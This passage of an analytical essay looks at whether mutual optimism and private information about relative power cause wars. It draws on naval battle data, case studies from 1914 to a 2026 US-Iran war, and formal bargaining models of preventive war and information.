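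But the alliance was a poorly kept secret. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed it on 7 October 1879 and promised to help each other with all their forces if Russia attacked either of them. German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)* notes that Kaiser Wilhelm I privately told Tsar Alexander II about it within a month. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Austro-German Alliance*, the two governments later published the treaty to dispel doubts about its character. The German government's official gazette printed part of the text on 3 February 1888, including the main article, which promised help against Russia, so Serbian ministers could have read it twenty years before the crisis.

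The treaty was defensive, and Serbia and Russia could not have read how far beyond it Germany would go. In January 1909 the Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, asked his German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia came to Serbia's aid. Moltke replied that Germany would support its ally even then. According to Peters's *Bosnian Crisis*, Germany also stressed its support for Austria-Hungary during the crisis. Russia gave way, the great powers accepted the annexation in April 1909, and there was no war.

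This sequence fits the theory reasonably well, since the crisis ended after Germany made its position clear. But Russia may have backed down because it was in no condition to fight, regardless of what it had believed about Germany. The case also does not illustrate the effect of a secret alliance, because the secret promise extended a published one.

#### Hostility as a rival explanation

The Bosnian case also raises the question of whether the data treat some alliances as secret long after their texts were published, when governments already knew about them. Scattered errors of this kind would usually make a real effect look smaller. According to *Chicago Policy Review*, the estimates may also be too low because the data leave out secret alliances that never came to light and public ones with secret clauses.

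A more serious problem is that governments often sign secret alliances because they expect or want a war, which could make the effect look larger than it is. In April 1866 Prussia made a secret treaty with Italy, which promised to join a war against Austria if Prussia started one within three months. The war began in June. Austria's ignorance may have contributed, but Prussia had sought the treaty because it was already preparing to fight. Lindsey makes this objection to Bas and Schub's study and to an earlier one by Lai (2004), who found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilised in secret. Controls for distance or type of government do not capture a plan to attack. Comparing the same rivals before and after a secret pact came to light would be more convincing, because disclosure removes the ignorance but not the hostility.

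The score does not account for the costs of war. In the example above, only B is mistaken, and it expects only an even fight. Its mistake rules out a deal only if war costs the two sides together less than 0.10 of the prize. The score also adds the ally's strength to A's, though allies do not always join the fight. Lindsey notes that the method cannot distinguish rational optimism from ordinary human overconfidence, since A may overrate the value of its secret.

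The results may not hold today because the data end in 1956, early in the nuclear age and before satellites began photographing other countries' forces.

### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey tested the theory without estimating anyone's beliefs. He studied sea battles in the age of sail, because an admiral who disliked his chances could usually leave. An army that retreats gives up territory, but a fleet that sailed away lost only water that neither side wanted to keep.

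Governments usually preferred preserving their fleets to fighting and losing. Peter the Great told his commanders to avoid battle unless they had a one-third superiority. Before the Battle of Beachy Head in 1690, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his council of war agreed unanimously to withdraw. Queen Mary's government feared an uprising at home and ordered him to fight whatever the odds. He lost badly, and a court martial acquitted him.

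Lindsey's prediction follows from what an admiral's choice to fight reveals about his fleet. Each admiral can see roughly how many guns the other has. If the weaker-looking admiral fights when he could have left, he probably knows something that makes his fleet better than it looks, such as the quality of his crews. The stronger-looking admiral may still attack, hoping that his opponent is as weak as he seems and will fail to get away. So the number of guns should predict the winner when one side has no choice but to fight, but not when both fight by choice, because hidden advantages should then offset visible ones.

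In Fey and Ramsay's 2007 model, a government that wants peace can always have it, but a fleet under sail could not always avoid battle. Pursuits could last for days, and a change in the wind could let a slow fleet escape or cause a faster one to be caught. An admiral could therefore gain from seeking battle with an opponent who wanted none, so mutual optimism could lead to a fight.

Lindsey collected 92 British naval battles in which each side had at least four ships. Both sides chose to fight in 34 of them, and in 20 one fleet caught another that was trying to escape. In the remaining 38, at least one side had no real choice, because it was protecting a convoy (17 battles), had no way out (19) or had orders to fight regardless (2). He compared each side's share of the guns (or of the ships, if the number of guns was missing) with the share of enemy ships it sank or captured.

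When only one side wanted the battle or could have avoided it, that side usually won, taking on average 45 per cent of the enemy's ships, net of its own losses. Guns also predicted the result in these battles. The table applies the estimates from Lindsey's simplest model to fleets of different relative strength.

| Share of the guns | Enemy ships taken, all other battles | Enemy ships taken, both sides chose to fight |
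|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 23% | 4% |
| 60% | 38% | 5% |

When both sides chose to fight, fleets with 60 per cent and 40 per cent of the guns differed by less than 3 percentage points in the share of enemy ships they took. In the other battles, the fleet with 60 per cent took about 30 points more. A poor measure of strength cannot explain the smaller difference, because the same measure worked well in the other battles.

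The last column also reveals a weakness, because fleets that both chose to fight captured very few of each other's ships, whichever had more guns. With so few captures, the number of guns could hardly have predicted them, even if neither admiral had a hidden advantage. When Lindsey instead measured the result by historians' verdicts on who won, or by a count of ships lost, the difference between the two kinds of battle went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. In the abstract of his published article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), Lindsey claims only that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" in battles that both sides could have avoided.

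Retreat may also have carried a higher penalty than Lindsey supposes. He cites the execution of Admiral John Byng in 1757, after the Battle of Minorca, as an example of the penalty for losing. But the court martial condemned Byng for failing to do his utmost against the French, and British officers could well have concluded that caution was dangerous too. This barely weakens the main result. If outnumbered admirals had fought out of fear, they would have lost as expected from their gun numbers, but Lindsey found the opposite.

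Lindsey infers from his findings that admirals judged their chances well, since badly deluded ones would not have won so regularly when they could choose whether to fight. That is fair, but winning this way takes little judgment. An admiral who leaves when he counts more enemy ships than his own, and attacks when he counts fewer, will win most of the battles he chooses even if he is not a good judge of anything harder to see. Admirals also had more experience than most national leaders, who start at most one or two wars in a career, and had prize money and their own lives at stake. So the naval evidence supports the idea that private information can lead both sides to choose a fight, but gives little support to Blainey's view that most of those who fight are too optimistic.

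Lindsey's test avoids the problem of selecting on wars by examining who won, but for the same reason it cannot show how much optimism raises the risk of a fight. His data include only battles and omit every meeting in which two confident admirals sailed on without fighting.

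## What did the two sides expect in particular wars?

Researchers who count guns or treaties have to infer what governments believed. For some wars, conference minutes, diaries, intercepted cables and later admissions give more direct evidence, though much more survives for some governments than for others.

### July 1914

After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, refused to negotiate and began shelling Belgrade on 29 July. Herwig's *Military Doomsday Machine* (2011) describes the entry of Germany, Russia, France and Britain as a linked series of decisions. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, which Debs thinks was certain to cause a European war. Both France, Russia's ally, and Germany, its enemy, celebrated. In Berlin, the Bavarian general Karl von Wenninger wrote in his diary that people were shaking hands in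 the corridors of the Prussian war ministry.

This looks like a clear case of mutual optimism, but officials could have been pleased for other reasons. Debs points out that a government may welcome its enemy's decision to fight because it justifies the government's own decision. Russia's mobilisation removed Bethmann's worry that the Social Democrats would see Germany as the aggressor. A German officer could have been relieved about this whatever he thought of Germany's chances. French officials had reason to feel more confident, because Russia's decision meant that France would not face Germany alone.

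According to Debs, Russian leaders doubted that they would win but preferred war because their resolve was high. Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909, which may help explain why its ministers would accept poor odds in 1914. If this is right, Russia and Germany did not disagree much about their relative strength. If Russia put its chance of winning at 40 per cent and Germany put its own at 60 per cent, for example, the two estimates would match, and the costs of war would leave room for a deal. Russia's resolve still matters in Debs's 2022 model because it kept Germany from taking the mobilisation as a sign of a stronger Russian army.

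Johnson sees more optimism in Russia. In his RSIS commentary he grants that Russia may have had the fewest illusions of any great power in 1914, but argues that it still badly underestimated its opponents, since it planned to attack Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. But the plan is weak evidence of confidence, because Russia had promised France an early attack on Germany, and a government that doubts it can win alone has good reason to keep such a promise.

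More information about the size of the armies would probably have changed little in 1914. The general staffs knew roughly how many men their rivals could mobilise, but they could not know how well an offensive would work against modern weapons. The missing information most likely to have mattered was whether Britain would fight. After Grey's warning of 29 July, Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation, which suggests an earlier warning might have had more effect.

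Fear of decline is the main rival explanation to mutual optimism. Jagow later said that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Russian leaders also expected to be much stronger by then, so the two governments agreed on this point. Better information about Russia's army would have confirmed Moltke's fear, and Russia could not easily have credibly promised never to use its new strength.

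### Japan and the United States, 1941

In 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and the United States had about four times Japan's military capabilities. Japan attacked anyway in December 1941. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, asks how two such unequal states could both see a way to win.

In his model, two countries bargain over a prize in each of two rounds. The stronger one makes an offer, and the weaker one accepts it or fights. If a war in the first round is decisive, the winner keeps the prize in both rounds. If it ends in stalemate, the stronger country makes a new offer. The more unequal the two sides are, the more likely the war is to be decisive. Each country knows its own capabilities and resolve but has to guess its rival's.

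Suppose that the weaker country is either fragile or sturdy, and that war costs each side 0.05 of one round's prize.

| Weaker country | Chance that the war is decisive | Its chance of winning outright | Stronger country's chance of winning outright | Chance of stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Sturdy | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If there were only one round, a fragile country would accept 0.03 of the prize and a sturdy one would insist on 0.10. If the stronger country offered 0.03, it would gain 0.07 if its rival was fragile and lose 0.60 if it was sturdy, so it would take the risk only if it put the chance of a sturdy rival below about 10 per cent. With two rounds that count equally, the fragile country would accept 0.13 in total and the sturdy one would insist on 0.30. The gain from the lower offer would rise to 0.17 while the possible loss stayed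 at 0.60, so the stronger country would take the risk if it put the chance of a sturdy rival below about 22 per cent.

The threshold rises partly because a decisive victory wins the second prize as well as the first. The fragile country also knows that it would probably collapse before it could reach a stalemate and bargain again, so it accepts worse terms. A large advantage in strength can therefore make a government more willing to risk war, because it hopes to crush its rival and avoid ever making concessions.

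The full model adds uncertainty about resolve on both sides. The stronger country makes a low offer that only a fragile and irresolute rival accepts, so after a refusal it knows that its rival is sturdy, resolute or both. Suppose it initially put the chance that its rival was sturdy at 20 per cent and the chance that it was resolute at 60 per cent. The refusal raises its estimate of the chance that the rival is sturdy only to 29 per cent, because a fragile but resolute rival would also have refused. The stronger country then puts its own chance of winning outright at 61 per cent.

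A sturdy rival has a 15 per cent chance of winning outright and a 50 per cent chance of holding out to a stalemate. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the stronger country will then tire and offer generous terms, it puts its chance of success at 45 per cent. This estimate and the stronger country's add up to 106 per cent. Debs calls this mutual optimism about the path to victory. This standard is looser than the one in the bargaining model because it leaves out the costs of war, so there may still be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

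Japan's side of the case fits this model well, and the evidence dates from before the attack. Ahead of the conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941, Japanese officials wrote that it was almost impossible to expect the United States to surrender. They thought the war might still end through "a great change in American public opinion", which could follow from Japanese victories in the south or from Britain's surrender. They were therefore relying on the Americans losing the will to fight and on Germany succeeding against Britain.

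The American side is harder to fit to the model. To show that Washington hoped to crush Japan, Debs quotes Roosevelt's call at Casablanca in January 1943 for the elimination of Japanese war power, and a similar statement from October 1944. Roosevelt made both statements well after Pearl Harbor, and in them he described what he wanted without estimating how soon Japan would collapse. Japan, the weaker country, also attacked first, whereas in the model the weaker country refuses an offer.

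Later evidence from Tokyo supports the idea that the two governments disagreed mostly about staying power. Japan's situation was desperate by the summer of 1945, yet its leaders planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer terms. When the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki took it as a sign that they were tiring, and told business leaders who wanted to accept it that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". American officials, who were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, concluded on 27 July that the main obstacle to surrender was the army leadership's faith in inadequate defences. So Washington knew what Tokyo expected, but this did not correct the Japanese leaders' mistake.

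By 9 August, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and one day after the Soviet Union declared war, Suzuki had changed his mind and urged the cabinet to accept the Potsdam Declaration if the emperor could keep his position. News of the second bomb, on Nagasaki, then made him fear that the United States would keep dropping bombs instead of invading, which would leave Japan no way to inflict the casualties its plan required. The army minister, Korechika Anami, still wanted to fight for better terms. The inner council split three against three, and the emperor decided to surrender. Historians dispute whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war mattered more. Debs thinks they may never settle the question, but both events damaged the plan.

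Better information probably would not have prevented the attack in 1941. Japan already had the figures on steel, ships and population. It lacked a reliable forecast of how long Americans would fight, and nobody in Washington could have provided one, because the attack itself did much to create American resolve. Congress had been deeply divided over entering the war, but it declared war the day after Pearl Harbor with only one vote against.

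Several scholars instead explain the decision by fear of decline. They argue that Japanese leaders chose a war they would probably lose because they expected the alternative to be slow subjection to American economic power. Debs defended a version of this argument with Nuno Monteiro in 2020, but his newer model qualifies it. In the model, a weak state that distrusts a strong state's promises can ask for more at once to compensate for the concessions it expects to lose later, so distrust changes the terms of a deal without making war more likely. Debs accepts, however, that a large and rapid change in relative power can cause war, and the American oil embargo of 1941 threatened to weaken Japan's navy that much and that quickly. Both explanations can apply, since fear of decline made peace look bad and hope that the Americans would tire made war look less hopeless.

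### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Debs reports that Russia was about five times as strong as Ukraine by the standard index of national capabilities. The index ends in 2016, so it misses six years in which Ukraine's army gained experience and reformed. Most Western analysts nevertheless expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly and the Ukrainian army to collapse. Vladimir Putin planned to seize the capital and replace the government. His speech on the day of the invasion was confident, but a president announcing an invasion would almost certainly sound confident whatever he expected, so the plan is better evidence of his expectations. The columns that Russia sent towards Kyiv made sense only if resistance would be brief.

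Putin's vanity or isolation cannot fully explain the mistake, since foreign analysts with good intelligence made it too. The analysts could see the tanks and aircraft on both sides, so their error must have been about what those forces would achieve. Johnson similarly writes in the RSIS commentary that Russia underestimated Ukraine's ability and resolve, the breadth of the sanctions and the support that Ukraine would receive from NATO countries. Apart from Ukraine's ability, these all depended on what people would be willing to do.

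The clearest evidence of what Ukraine expected is a later admission by its commander-in-chief, General Valery Zaluzhny. In November 2023, after Ukraine's summer offensive had stalled, he said it had been his "mistake" to assume that heavy losses would stop Russia. By his count, at least 150,000 Russians had died, which he thought would have ended the war in any other country. Kyiv had hoped that its stronger enemy would tire, as Tokyo had hoped in 1941. Debs treats this as evidence that his model applies beyond the Pacific War.

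It is less certain that this hope helped cause the war. Zaluzhny was describing how, once the fighting had begun, Ukraine expected to win. Before February 2022, Ukraine's leaders doubted that a full invasion would come, so they may not have thought much about how such a war would go. According to a *Washington Post* reconstruction that Debs cites, American officials struggled to convince President Volodymyr Zelensky of the danger even as they published details of the Russian build-up. A government that doubts an attack is coming can refuse concessions without believing it would do well in a war.

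Putin would have needed better information about how Ukrainians would behave under attack and how long Western governments would pay to help them. Those governments had not yet decided, so even a perfect spy in Washington or Berlin could not have told him how much they would send.

Johnson also thinks that Russia acted on an exaggerated fear for its own security. If so, Russia attacked partly to stop Ukraine from growing stronger and closer to the West, which makes the war at least partly preventive. The effects of fear and optimism are hard to separate. Even a fearful Russia might have kept waiting if it had expected two years of heavy losses, and without that fear it would have had less reason to attack, even if it expected an easy victory.

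### The United States, Israel and Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The archives are closed, so the evidence on what each government expected comes from public statements, leaks, journalists and commentators.

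Before the attack, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright dismissed concern about the oil market, noting that prices had hardly moved during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. After the attack, Iran used cheap drones to strike a few targets near the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Insurers and shipping companies judged the route unsafe, and tanker traffic stopped. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator and political opponent of the president, said after a closed briefing that the administration had no plan for reopening the strait.

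In *Overconfidence is the Achilles’ heel of leaders*, written a few weeks into the war, the political scientist Toft blames overconfidence on recent success. American forces had intervened in Venezuela in January 2026 and got quick results with little loss, and the June 2025 war had also ended quickly. Citing Blainey, Toft argues that such victories lead a government to expect its next opponent to be as manageable as the last.

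Toft's essay is commentary, and it presents no record of what officials said to each other about Venezuela. A government that has just won two short campaigns should also think somewhat better of its own forces. If Toft is right, the error was to treat Venezuela as a good guide to Iran, whose government believed its survival was at stake and so had far more reason to take risks.

American war aims suggest high hopes. According to People Daily, President Trump wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear weapons programme, end its ability to strike its neighbours, stop its support for allied militants and make it possible for Iranians to topple their leaders. He also demanded "unconditional surrender". A president may demand more than he expects to get, but killing the head of state on the first day and inviting the population to revolt is how a government would fight if it thought its enemy might collapse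 at once, as the stronger side hopes in Debs's model.

Iran's hope resembled the weaker side's. The Levant Files' *Battle of the Blockades Leaves Tehran Running Out of Time* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that Iranian leaders expected closing the strait to cause a worldwide economic breakdown and force Washington to ask for terms. This is a second-hand account of what they expected once the fighting had started. No comparable account of Tehran's expectations before 28 February is public, so there is little basis for saying that optimism made Iran stubborn in the talks.

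For a while, Iran's calculation looked sound. On 12 June its foreign minister declared Iran "the winner of the war" (Hafezi, Stewart and Holland, Reuters, 2026). On 17 June the two governments signed an interim agreement that reopened the strait, gave negotiators 60 days to settle the nuclear question and promised Iran a $300 billion reconstruction fund. The agreement met none of Trump's original aims. Trump called it "very strong" and said that if he didn't like it, the United States would go back to bombing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

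Both governments had domestic reasons to claim victory, so their claims are weak evidence of what they believed. But the truce broke down on 8 July after Iranian attacks on commercial ships, and the United States resumed its blockade of Iran. Blainey would expect a truce to break down after fighting that had not shown which side was stronger. Toft wrote in March that the two sides' beliefs about their relative power were already converging, which now looks premature.

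By September the position had changed. The Levant Files reports that the blockade had stopped Iran's seaborne oil exports since July and that Iran's foreign trade had fallen by 25 to 35 per cent. American escorts helped neighbouring producers ship about 7.5 million barrels a day, more than 40 per cent of the region's earlier volume, and the oil price stayed below $100. President Masoud Pezeshkian favoured renewed talks. In a *Time* commentary, *How the War is Changing the Geography of Iran’s Influence*, Azizi (2026) agrees that Iran was under enormous pressure but argues that it could still do damage elsewhere. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen opened an offensive that month and threatened shipping in the Red Sea.

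The war still has no settlement. In late September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal under which Iran would reopen the strait and Washington would lift the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In October the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, called the latest American response "insufficient", according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). The Republicans then lost control of Congress in elections that many observers thought the war's unpopularity and high prices had influenced. On 30 November Rezaei threatened to strike American-owned data centres in the region if Washington resumed military action, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. Iran's estimate of American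 staying power looked right in June and wrong in September, and that assessment may change again.

Better information could have corrected some of the American errors. Toft writes that Washington did not realise how much military capacity Iran had rebuilt and dispersed since June 2025. The United States has had no embassy in Tehran since 1979, so it relied on CIA networks of uncertain quality and on Israeli sources with interests of their own. Inspectors or better agents might have found some of the weapons. Toft attributes the failure to foresee the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to a lack of imagination, since the United States had spent four years helping Ukraine use cheap drones against a stronger army and could have asked what Iran would do with them.

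The rival explanation is that Washington went to war to stop Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon, one of the motives The Philadelphia Inquirer lists. A government with this aim might attack even if it agreed with Tehran about how the war would go, because it would not trust Iran's promises about its future programme. Iran had its own grounds for distrust, since Trump had abandoned the previous nuclear agreement in 2018. The threat was probably less urgent than Trump suggested. He said in February that Iran was developing missiles that could reach the United States, but his own government's intelligence agencies thought this would take until 2035.

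### Forces and resolve

The table groups the misjudgements in these four wars by what the government got wrong. Most come from the accounts above, and the two German ones from the July Crisis come from Fearon.

| War | Wrong about forces or fighting ability | Wrong about resolve or staying power |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Russia, about its enemies' armies | Germany, about Russia and about Britain |
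| 1941 | None recorded | Japan, about the United States |
| 2022 | Russia, about Ukraine's army | Russia, about Ukraine and about Ukraine's Western supporters; Ukraine, about Russia |
| 2026 | United States, about Iran's rebuilt arsenal and about its means of closing the strait | United States, about Iran's government; Iran, about the United States |

Eight of the twelve errors concern resolve or staying power. The count is rough, because someone else could split or merge the entries, the American misjudgement of Iran's government is inferred from war aims, and the entry on Iran's misjudgement of the United States is provisional. The count also leaves out crises that ended peacefully. Of the four errors about forces, only the one about Iran's arsenal concerned something an inspector might have counted. The other three were about how well armies would fight or what they could do with weapons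 everyone knew they had.

In each war, the attacker also had reason to fear that waiting would make things worse. Germany feared a rearmed Russia, Japan feared losing its oil, Russia feared a Ukraine tied to the West, and the United States and Israel feared an Iranian bomb. Optimism may have determined how these governments acted on their fears. Moltke wanted war soon because he expected Germany's chances to shrink. He was hopeful about a war in 1914 but pessimistic about one in 1917.

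Resolve is harder to observe than military forces, partly because a government may not know its own. The American public became far more willing to fight Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Western governments decided how much to help Ukraine only after they saw that its army would hold. A rival estimating resolve before a war has to predict how people will react to future events, including its own attack.

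## Would better information about relative power prevent war?

In the basic bargaining model, better information about relative power would prevent war. The rival described earlier wins with probability 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. A proposer that can't tell which type it faces will often offer 0.15 and risk war. A proposer that knows offers a strong rival 0.65 and a weak one 0.15, and both types accept. Better information also prevents war when both sides start out uncertain, provided they interpret the facts the same way.

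Only the proposer gains from this knowledge. If strong and weak rivals are equally likely, its expected share rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while each type of rival gets the same as before. If the proposer is confident enough that its rival is strong, it makes an offer that even a strong rival would accept. Full information would then prevent no war, and a weak rival would lose 0.50 of the prize. So weak states have a reason to resist transparency even in the model where it works best.

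In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) points out a strong implication of this model, which is that a government that knows the odds would always rather appease a dissatisfied rival than fight it, however much the rival wants. Suppose the rival would win nine times in ten and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The rival would accept 0.72 of the prize, leaving the other side 0.28, compared with the 0.08 it could expect from fighting. The difference is the fifth that war would have destroyed.

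The model also assumes that both governments learn everything, that their relative strength won't change, and that each has the same army it would have if no one were observing it.

### When only one side learns the truth

Fey and Ramsay state, without proof, that when both sides are optimistic, fully informing one of them makes war certain, even if the two would otherwise have kept the peace. Their example of the untested weapon shows why.

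In that example, A has the weapon, B has a defence, and C has nothing. A beats C nine times in ten, B beats A seven times in ten, every other pairing is even, and peace means an equal split. When each government knows only its own type, two Bs stay at peace despite their optimism. An A would attack in any case, so a B's decision to attack matters only against rivals that hold back, and against those it has only an even chance.

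Now suppose country 1 learns country 2's type, and country 2 knows this. Both are Bs. Country 1 sees that it has only an even chance of winning and holds back. But it would hold back against a B whatever its own type, because even an A would rather keep half the prize than attack a rival with gas masks. Country 2 can no longer conclude from this restraint that its rival is not an A. Its estimate of its chance of winning goes back to 17/30, the average against all three types. After costs, that chance is worth more than half the prize, so country 2 attacks.

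The argument works with other numbers too. A fully informed government attacks only when war would give it more than the settlement, and in those cases war is bad for its rival. If it does not attack, the rival can rule out those cases, so a rival that was already optimistic has even more reason to attack.

Working through all nine pairings in the example gives the following count.

| Who knows the rival's type | Pairings that end in war |
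|---|---|
| Neither country | 5 of 9 |
| One country | 7 of 9 |
| Both countries | 4 of 9 |

When only one country is informed, seven pairings lead to war. The uninformed country attacks whenever it is an A or a B, which accounts for six of them, and the seventh occurs when an informed A learns it faces a C. When both countries are fully informed, an A still fights a B or a C, because the stronger country prefers war to half the prize.

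Those last four wars happen only because the split is fixed and country 2 knows that country 1 is informed. If country 1 had learned the truth in secret, country 2 would have interpreted country 1's restraint as before, and the two Bs would have stayed at peace. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, informing only the proposer ends every war, because no one else was uncertain. One-sided information is therefore dangerous in some settings and harmless in others, and it's hard to tell in advance which kind of setting a real crisis is.

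### Learning about one's own strength

A government may not know how good its own army is. Governments try to find out through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, according to *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026). In the paper's model, a proposer makes one offer to a rival, and at first neither knows how strong the rival is. The rival can spend resources to find out, and the proposer can't see whether it has done so.

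Suppose the rival's chance of winning could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, all equally likely, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If neither side knows more than this, both expect the rival to win half the time. The proposer offers 0.40 and the rival accepts, so their shared ignorance does not lead to war.

But a rival that is only just willing to accept an offer also has the strongest reason to check, because even slightly good news would lead it to refuse. A rival that has checked knows exactly what war is worth to it, somewhere from 0.25 to 0.55. The best offer to such a rival is 0.45, which it refuses a third of the time. The table applies the model's solution to these numbers.

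| Cost to the rival of finding out | Chance that it has found out | Proposer's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 0.42 | 40% |
| 0.035 | 87% | 0.41 | 42% |
| 0.05 | none | 0.40 | none |

The risk of war is highest when learning about relative power is moderately costly. The proposer then can't be sure that its rival has checked, so it offers less than it would to a rival it knew was informed. If the cost of learning falls from 0.05 to 0.035, the risk rises from zero to 42 per cent.

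The danger here arises because only the rival sees the test results. If the proposer saw them too, it could match its offer to them. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev, which found that uncertainty about gunpowder artillery at first fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century. Later battles showed everyone what cannon could do, which led states to similar beliefs and reduced conflict.

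### Learning what winning is worth

Better private information can also make peace more likely, at least when it is about the stakes. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two rivals in a confrontation that continues until one of them concedes. The further it escalates, the greater the risk of a disaster that neither controls, such as a wider war. A side that concedes gets 1, its opponent gets 1 plus whatever prevailing is worth to it, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each side has only a private estimate of what prevailing is worth to itself.

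Sorokin and Winter prove that if the two rivals start out alike and both estimates become more accurate without rising on average, the confrontation is more likely to end peacefully. Each side also expects to do better. The table gives their figures for the case where the true benefit is equally likely to be any value from zero to a maximum.

| Largest possible benefit | Chance of peace if neither side knows its benefit | Chance of peace if each knows its own |
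|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 53.3% |

The reason is that either side can end the confrontation alone. In the first row, when both sides know their own benefits, a government that values the prize at 0.2 gives in after running about a 2 per cent risk of disaster. One that values it at 0.5 will run a risk of 18 per cent, and one that values it at 0.8 a risk of 55 per cent. When two of these governments meet, the danger ends when the one that values the prize less gives in. Better information makes some governments give in sooner and others hold out longer, and those that give in sooner have more effect on the outcome. This is only the intuition, because every government also adjusts its strategy when the information changes. Most of the proof shows that this adjustment doesn't reverse the result.

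Raising the stakes, by contrast, makes peace less likely. If both sides' benefits tend to be larger, both persist longer and can end up worse off.

When only one of two matched rivals becomes slightly better informed, peace still becomes more likely, but the initial gain is half as large as when both do. If the rivals start out unequal, a small improvement on one side can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter give an example in which one side knows its benefit exactly, while the other's estimates all lie close to the average. Peace is then more than 99.99 per cent likely, because the badly informed side gives in almost at once against most opponents. If that side learns a little more, it holds out longer and peace becomes less likely.

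These results have little bearing on relative power. Sorokin and Winter write that theirs "is not the familiar transparency argument", since neither side learns anything about the other. They assume that the prize's value to one side is unrelated to its value to the other. That assumption fails for relative strength, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to one. The difference also matters in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, where more uncertainty about relative strength always means more war, but more uncertainty about a state's own costs can mean less. A government still has good reason to work out what a territory would be worth after the costs of taking and holding it.

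### Wars between governments that know everything

Fearon identified two obstacles to a deal, private information and the commitment problem. Even complete information about strength would not remove the commitment problem.

Suppose a declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from the next period on with probability only 0.3. War costs each side 0.1. The territory's total value, now and in the future, is 1, of which 0.1 comes from its use today and 0.9 from its use from the next period on. Both governments know all of this.

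If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it keeps the peace, the most it can have today is the whole of today's value, 0.1. From the next period, its rival could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting and will accept nothing less, so the declining state can keep at most 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

and it attacks.

Both governments would be better off if the rising state could make a promise that its rival believed. If the rising state gave up everything today and left its rival 56 per cent of the territory afterwards, the declining state would get just over 0.60. The rising state would get about 0.40, twice the 0.20 it expects from war now. But once it is strong, the rising state can get at least 60 per cent by threatening to fight, and nothing stops it from doing so. The declining state knows this, so it does not believe the promise.

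Whether war follows depends on the size of the shift.

| Declining state's chance of winning from the next period | Most it can get from peace | Value of attacking now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.60 | peace possible |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | peace possible |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | war |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.60 | war |

The speed of the shift also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in four steps of 0.1, one each period, peace could still be worth 0.61 to it, just enough for a deal. Under Powell's general condition, which Debs restates, no deal will hold if the rising state's expected payoff from war next period, weighted by 0.9, exceeds its expected payoff from war today by more than the total cost of war. In the example, where the whole drop comes in one period, the difference is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34, which is more than the cost of 0.20.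 If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.6, the difference would be 0.07, below the cost of war.

Powell traces two other kinds of war to the same cause. One is a war over something that affects future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A government that gives up such a place makes its rival stronger and can expect further demands. The other is a war brought on by the advantage of striking first. Suppose each of two states would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, and war costs each 0.1. Each expects 0.55 from a surprise attack. These add up to 1.10, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. The same happens with mutual optimism, but here the two governments agree on the odds. Both would be better off with an equal split if they could bind themselves not to attack.

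Powell adds a different cause of war, the cost of staying armed to deter attack. Suppose each side must spend 0.15 of the prize on deterring the other for as long as the rivalry lasts. Peace then leaves 0.70 to divide. A war that costs each side 0.1 and ends the rivalry leaves 0.80, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

All of this assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. In the preventive-war example, the winner keeps the whole territory. If the loser could recover and become a threat again, attacking now would be worth less than 0.6, and the shift in power would have to be larger to cause a war. Most wars end in a settlement, so the example probably makes preventive war look more attractive than it usually is.

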